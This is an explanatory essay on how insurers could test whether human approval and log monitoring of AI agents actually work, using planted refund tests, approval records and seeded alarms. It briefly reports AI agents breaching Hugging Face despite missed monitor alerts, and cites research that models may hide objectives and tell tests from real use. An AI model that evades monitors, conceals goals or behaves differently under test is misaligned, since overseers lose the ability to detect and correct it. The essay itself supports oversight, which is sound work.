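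OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This deserves some skepticism, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to detect exactly this kind of behavior. The monitor will not have that advantage in the next incident. OpenAI's staff had also already received alerts two weeks and six days before the breach, so the page would have been the latest in a series of warnings.

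Hua and colleagues wrote rules for checking agents' logs, such as limits on payments and bans on deleting things without permission, and ran them on three sets of test tasks. The rules found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many misses occurred because the log recorded a user's permission only as part of a conversation, which a fixed rule cannot interpret. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other important details in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

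Harmful runs are rare in most real work, so a false positive rate of 7.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a violation. The improved rules would catch about 80 of the 100 violations and raise about 730 false alarms, or about nine for every violation caught. A person would still have to sort through them. Hua and colleagues designed their rules to settle claims that a user has already made, where false alarms are less of a burden than in daily monitoring.

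Vendors often report a single accuracy figure, which hides this problem. The Hacker News (2026) describes a system from the security company Intezer that investigated 25 million alerts and passed fewer than 2% of them to a human analyst, with a claimed accuracy of 98%. If that accuracy applies to all the alerts, the system was wrong about 500,000 of them, and it matters whether those errors were false alarms or missed attacks. If only one alert in a thousand were real, software that dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate.

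Automated log review can also fail when a firm is investigating an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. Agents can also accidentally leave misleading evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an attack by AI. The SANS article suggests that rebuilding systems from clean copies may be better than reconstructing an attack from such evidence.

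A much simpler rule might have been enough for the retailer. If the log recorded whether each customer had sent a photograph, an alert on the weekly total of refunds without one would have shown an unusual rise soon after the broken-glass phrase spread. The software could also hold further refunds until someone responded to the alert. A false alarm would then delay refunds to some honest customers, but the retailer would no longer depend on somebody choosing to open the log.

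### What incident reports leave out

OpenAI's technical report is more candid than one might expect about the company's own failure, and it includes missed warnings. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. The May observation and the alerts of June 27 and July 5 came before that period, so the account of how staff handled them is mainly OpenAI's own. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded.

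Incident reports also leave out nearly all the cases in which someone used a log to prevent harm. Suppose an agent at each of 100 firms starts to do something harmful. At 60 of them, someone reads an alert and stops the agent before it does damage, and the firm publishes nothing. The other 40 suffer losses and publish reports. Anyone who read only the reports would conclude that logs always fail, even though they worked in 60% of cases. The reports would give the same impression if the true share were 5% or 95%. Even Hugging Face's successful detection became public only because it came too late to keep the agents out.

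## How underwriters could test whether a control works

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Their experiment is the best available trial of the checking process itself, though it did not involve AI agents.

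### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Judging by audit prices, many auditors under the old system were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. The formal rules were strict, though. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

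The researchers and the regulator randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

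Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

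The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in average pollution, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks that difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

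Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements would do little on their own if auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient.

Certification of AI agents has the same weak point, because a vendor chooses its own AIUC-1 auditor. An insurer could instead choose the auditor, pay the fee out of the premium, and send a second auditor to one client in five without warning. If an audit costs $5,000, the second audits add an average of $1,000 per client. Paying enough to get an honest first audit may add more than that, since the fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price.

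The analogy has limits. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity, while an insurer can do little more than withdraw a discount or refuse cover. It is also easier to remeasure a plant's emissions than a clerk's attention. Two honest auditors who look at the same screenshot of the retailer's approval setting will reach the same conclusion, whether or not the clerk pays attention. Independent auditors help only if they measure something that differs between a control that works and one that doesn't.

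### Planted tests for the person who approves

For decades, investigators have covertly tested airport screeners by trying to carry fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Threat image projection software automates this kind of test. It adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it.

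Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who supervise AI agents. A firm would plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer misses. After misses, the reviewer would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They haven't tried this with agents, so the airport precedent is the main evidence that an organization can run such tests routinely.

An underwriter could test the retailer's control by putting a fake refund request in the clerk's queue, perhaps copied from an old fraud with the names changed. If she approves it, the software cancels the payment. The requests have to look ordinary, because a clerk will soon learn to recognize a dummy customer with no past orders.

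An underwriter then has to decide how many tests to run and how many the clerk may miss. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 10. If her catch rate is c and each test is an independent trial of the same difficulty, her chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45c⁸(1 − c)² + 10c⁹(1 − c) + c¹⁰

The three terms are her chances of stopping exactly eight, nine and ten of the fake refunds. The table compares this test with a longer one that has the same 80% pass mark.

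| True catch rate | Chance of stopping at least 8 of 10 | Chance of stopping at least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | About 4 in a million | Practically zero |

Ten tests are enough to expose a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but they are much worse at telling a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If half of all reviewers catch 90% and the other half catch 70%, about 29% of those who pass a ten-test check are from the weaker half. With forty tests, that share falls to about 10%. The retailer's clerk answers 6,000 prompts in twenty working days, so forty tests in that time would add two a day to her queue.

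The underwriter also needs to know how many ordinary refunds the clerk refuses, because a clerk who refuses everything would get a perfect score. The pass rates in the table assume that her misses are independent. If she misses several in a row when she is tired, the result will depend more on when the tests arrive, which is a reason to spread the tests over whole shifts.

Planted tests may improve the performance they measure. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A clerk who sees a few planted bad refunds every day has more reason to expect one. The client is safer while the tests continue, but the insurer shouldn't assume that the catch rate will last after they stop.

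The main work is writing realistic cases and connecting them to the approval screen. At half an hour per case, forty cases would take twenty hours. The cases can also cover only tricks their author has thought of, and before the fraud, nobody at the retailer would have written one about broken glass.

The insurer, or someone it pays, should choose the test cases, because results can depend on who runs the tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the airport screening agency's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance at some airports, which came to light when an outside contractor ran separate tests. A support manager who wants a premium credit has a similar reason to choose easy cases.

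### What approval records can show

Most approval software can record when each request appeared and when the reviewer answered it. Analyzing these records costs little and doesn't require fake refunds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when requests become more complex. They also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions may not be reviewing the requests.

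Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about override rates, the share of an agent's decisions that people reverse. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were bad, but a change in it can still be informative. If a clerk refuses 3% of requests in the first hour of her shift and none in the last, and the software sends her requests in random order, her attention has probably slipped.

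Requests per reviewer may be the most useful number on a form because the underwriter can use it to check whether reviewers have enough time. A clerk who spends one minute on each of 300 refunds needs five hours. If she also answers the phone for six hours of an eight-hour shift, she has only two hours for refunds and can't be spending a minute on each.

An underwriter can also check the records for requests that avoid the approval step. The Gujarat auditors' readings were suspicious because so many fell just below the legal limit, and the same pattern could appear around the retailer's $200 threshold. Suppose last month's log has 400 refunds between $180 and $200 and 90 between $200 and $220. The agent may be splitting refunds, or customers may have learned to keep their requests under $200. There could be an innocent reason, such as a popular blender that costs $189, so the underwriter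 should ask the retailer before drawing a conclusion.

Underwriters can use all of these measures to detect inattention more reliably than to confirm attention, because a clerk who knows the insurer is timing her can wait a minute before approving. Mitchell and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to their own proposals. Approval records are therefore best used to decide which firms need planted tests.

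### Setting off an alarm on purpose

Engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered chaos engineering, in which they introduce faults into a system to see how well it handles them. Trout and colleagues recommend adapting this for AI agents, for example by corrupting one agent's output to see whether the fault spreads to others. The same method can be used to test whether anyone watches a log.

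The underwriter could have the agent issue ten $195 refunds to one dummy customer within an hour, then measure how long it takes someone to stop the agent. Recording when software first raised an alert and when a person first looked at it would show whether the alert or the response was slow, since each needs a different remedy. At the retailer's loss of $3,300 a day, responding in one day instead of ten would save about $30,000.

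One seeded event gives only one response time, which may depend heavily on when the event happens. A team that reacts in twenty minutes on a Tuesday morning may take two days on a holiday weekend. Four events a year at random times, including nights and weekends, would be a fairer test, though they would take a few hours' work and cause some disruption. A firm can still prepare by writing an alert for the exact pattern it expects, so the pattern has to change each time.

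Seeded events also create a risk that staff will mistake a real attack for a test. OpenAI's responders did something similar in June 2026, when they traced suspicious scanning to a hacking test and let it continue. Staff should treat every alert as real until the person who arranged the test confirms otherwise.

A simpler check is to ask who has opened the log. Many storage services can record each time someone reads a file, though a firm may have to switch this on. At the retailer, the access record would show that nobody had opened the log since the contractor set it up. This check takes almost no work and detects logs that nobody opens. It can't show whether anyone who opened the log read it, and a script that opens the file every morning would pass.

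### Scans and telemetry

Cyber insurers scan applicants' systems from outside in minutes, which has let them cover more small and medium-sized firms. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers that keep monitoring clients have fewer losses. They cite loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market over eight years. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020.

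This comparison is weak because it groups insurers by the result it is meant to explain. Even if all twenty were equally skilled, the luckiest five would have a lower loss ratio than the rest. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging more. Trout and colleagues note that Beazley and Corvus, two specialist insurers that also help clients prevent losses, report similarly low ratios. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Both findings fit the idea that active insurers prevent losses, but firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

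Trout and colleagues expect insurers of AI agents to start with frequent, labor-intensive audits and later get telemetry from cloud companies and model developers. These companies could report which model version a client uses, whether its content filter is on, how often its agent moves money and whether the agent asks for human approval when it should. If a vendor's update switched off the approval prompts, as happened to some Claude Code customers in August 2026, the insurer could find out the same day instead of after a claim.

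Telemetry would cost little per client once the connection exists, but building the connection depends on companies that may not want to share their customers' data. Telemetry also mostly shows that a control is present rather than whether it works. For example, a developer's servers could record that a clerk approved a refund, but not whether the customer's complaint was on her screen.

### Records that resist tampering

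In the "verifiable agent insurance" that Hua and colleagues propose, the company that provides an agent makes a specific promise, such as never paying more than $200 without approval. The company backs the promise with money in an account controlled by a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can alter. A user who believes the agent broke the promise posts a small deposit and files a claim. An independent verifier then applies a fixed rule to the agent's log. If the verifier finds a violation, the program pays the user a set amount and returns the deposit.

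An approval must come before the action and exactly match the session, the tool and all the details, so approval for a $250 refund to one customer can't cover a $280 refund to another. A provider can also promise to keep cumulative amounts below a limit, which would catch a $380 refund split into two of $190.

Hua and colleagues found that the arrangement cost less than one cent per session to run and delayed each tool call by less than a tenth of a second. They tested it on benchmark tasks and a small number of trial claims, so they don't know how it would work with real customers and disputes. They also acknowledge that a dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the account before genuine users could claim.

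A tamper-evident record helps an insurer because the firm can't secretly change it after a loss. But the clerk's two-second click would still satisfy the approval rule. The record proves that she approved the refund before the agent paid it, and it would preserve any evidence of whether she reviewed it carefully. Combined with planted tests, it would at least stop a manager from deleting the tests she failed.

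### Writing measurement into the contract

An application form could ask for the results of these tests. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking for a car's braking distance rather than whether it has brakes.

| Common question | Question that asks for a result |
|---|---|
| Does a person approve high-risk actions? | Which actions can the agent take without approval, and how many requests did each reviewer answer last month? |
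| Do your reviewers receive training? | How many planted tests did they face in the last 90 days, and how many did they stop? |
| Do you log the agent's actions? | When did someone last open the log, and what did they do about what they found? |
| Do you monitor for unusual activity? | How long did staff take to respond to each of the last four seeded events? |

A firm that has never run a test can honestly answer "none". That answer gives the underwriter more information than a "yes" to the first version and makes the form harder to misread.

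Insurers can also tie the premium credit to the test result. In the earlier example, a $30,000 credit for $10,000 of paperwork gave the retailer no reason to spend another $90,000 on real review. If the insurer instead pays the credit only when the clerk stops at least 32 of 40 planted refunds, a retailer that does only the paperwork loses $10,000. Real review with a 90% catch rate earns the credit 98% of the time, so it is worthwhile if it saves the retailer more than about $70,500 a year. The firm in the middle row of the earlier table, which would save $80,000, would now pay for review even without the threat of a $300,000 penalty.

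Insurers in other fields already vary prices by this much. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. They suggest that AI insurers develop a composite score like the one US property insurers use for fire protection, which rates each community's fire service, water supply and emergency communications on a scale from 0 to 105.5.

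A test result should also expire. A policy could require the firm to report any change to the model, the approval threshold, the agent's tools or the number of requests per reviewer, and to repeat the test afterward. Trout and colleagues recommend technical tests every quarter or so and a full audit every year, in two rounds with time in between to fix problems. Clients that fix them keep their terms, and the rest pay more or lose their cover at renewal. This seems better for honest firms than rescission, because they learn about a weak control while they can still repair it.

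Trout and colleagues want a large claim to be followed by a report that covers people's decisions as well as the technical fault, including whether the firm ignored warnings from earlier tests and whether its human oversight was working. Lawyers often have good reason to prevent such a report. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One, a bank that had suffered a data breach, to give the customers suing it a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned. The report was not protected by privilege, the right to keep certain legal communications and preparations out of court. A firm that gives its insurer a candid report may also worry that its opponents will get it.

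An insurer could reduce the conflict by asking for facts that existed before the loss, such as settings, logs and test results, and leaving opinions about blame to the lawyers. But a firm that measures a 14% catch rate and changes nothing has produced evidence of its own negligence, so its lawyers may advise against testing at all. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments change the rules on what firms must disclose in lawsuits and support anonymous incident reporting, as NASA does for aviation. Until then, an insurer probably has to make the test a condition of the credit, because cautious firms will otherwise choose not to test.

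Trout, the lead author of these recommendations, and three of his co-authors work for AIUC. Their paper compares four AI standards and rates only AIUC-1 as performance-based. It discloses the conflict of interest, and its authors also include people from universities and other insurers. The case for testing doesn't depend on AIUC, since Gujarat's regulator and airport security arrived at similar methods without it. But the paper's claim that certification can supply much of what underwriters need calls for more caution, because AIUC-1 treats human approval as optional and doesn't test reviewers.

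### Objections to testing

The most serious objection is cost. With the invented figures used earlier, the insurer saves money on a check that costs less than $18,500 per client, even if one client in ten leaves to avoid it. But the retailer in that example was worth $40,000 a year to its insurer. An insurer can't justify a $5,000 test for a shop that pays $3,000 for its whole policy. The software vendor could build planted tests into the approval screen and spread the cost over thousands of customers, but it would be testing its own product. For the smallest firms, insurers may do better to give no credit for human approval and rely on limits that software enforces.

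Testing also means watching employees. Mitchell and colleagues describe their own proposals as a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could use the data to judge staff. The retailer's clerk could fairly object if she were fired for missing fake refunds when her employer had given her 300 prompts a day and hidden the complaints. The insurer needs only the team's total, and the contract could forbid the employer from using individual results for discipline. Reporting only the total protects people in a team of twelve, but if there is only one clerk, the total is her individual result.

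Confidentiality matters most for telemetry and logs, which may contain customers' names and complaints. Under Hua and colleagues' design, the full log stays with the provider and only its fingerprint is published until there is a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest discounts for clients who share summary scores, and larger ones for those who give testers deeper access. A summary is enough to set a price, but the insurer has to trust whoever calculated it. To repeat one test in five, an insurer needs access to the original records for those tests.

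Firms will also prepare for any test that affects their premium. In Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates and could have run their pollution equipment only on those days. If planted refund requests arrive at random throughout the year, a firm can prepare only by reading every request carefully, which is what the insurer wants.

Preparation is harder to rule out when the test subject is the agent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioral test can prove the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. They cite evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. The argument is sound, but it applies to claims about what a model will never do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for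 narrower claims with moderate consequences, such as the claim that a clerk stops most bad refunds. A firm can test the clerk without involving the agent by putting fake requests directly into her queue.

### Underwriting the refund agent

Suppose the retailer applies for cover before the fraud, and the underwriter asks for a month of records instead of a signature. The retailer supplies them in an afternoon. They show that one clerk answered 6,000 requests, typically in two seconds, and refused none. Refunds cluster just below $200, and nobody has opened the log since the contractor left. The underwriter can already tell that the approval step is ineffective, but she runs ten planted tests so that the chief operating officer can see the result, and the clerk approves all ten.

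The underwriter gives no credit for human approval and offers a policy that pays at most $50,000 for wrongful refunds until the retailer makes some changes. She asks for a daily cap on refunds without a photograph, which can be much tighter than a cap on all refunds. A cap on all refunds would do little, because the 300 refunds above $200 already total more than $60,000 a day, and a fraud that adds $3,300 would not stand out from normal variation. She also asks for a one-day delay before payment, a ninety-day log and a named person who receives an alert when the agent reaches the cap.

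The retailer also changes the clerk's job. Software now adds up each customer's refunds, so splitting a payment no longer avoids review. It also ranks the large ones by how suspicious they look, and the clerk sees only the top forty each day, with the complaint on the screen. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes her 80 minutes, while reviewing 300 would take ten hours.

Two months later, an outside tester hired by the insurer plants 40 bad refunds over 20 working days, and the clerk stops 34. That is a catch rate of 85%, but with only 40 tests her true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. She also refuses a few honest customers, whom a colleague pays the next day. If the top 40 include 80% of the bad refunds, as in the earlier example, the approval step now stops about 68% of all bad refunds.

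The underwriter grants the credit for a year, provided the retailer passes another test after six months and reports any change to the threshold, the ranking software or the clerk's workload. She also replaces the application's statement that a person approves every refund above $200 with one that a person reviews the 40 most suspicious refunds each day and stopped 34 of 40 planted ones in the latest test.
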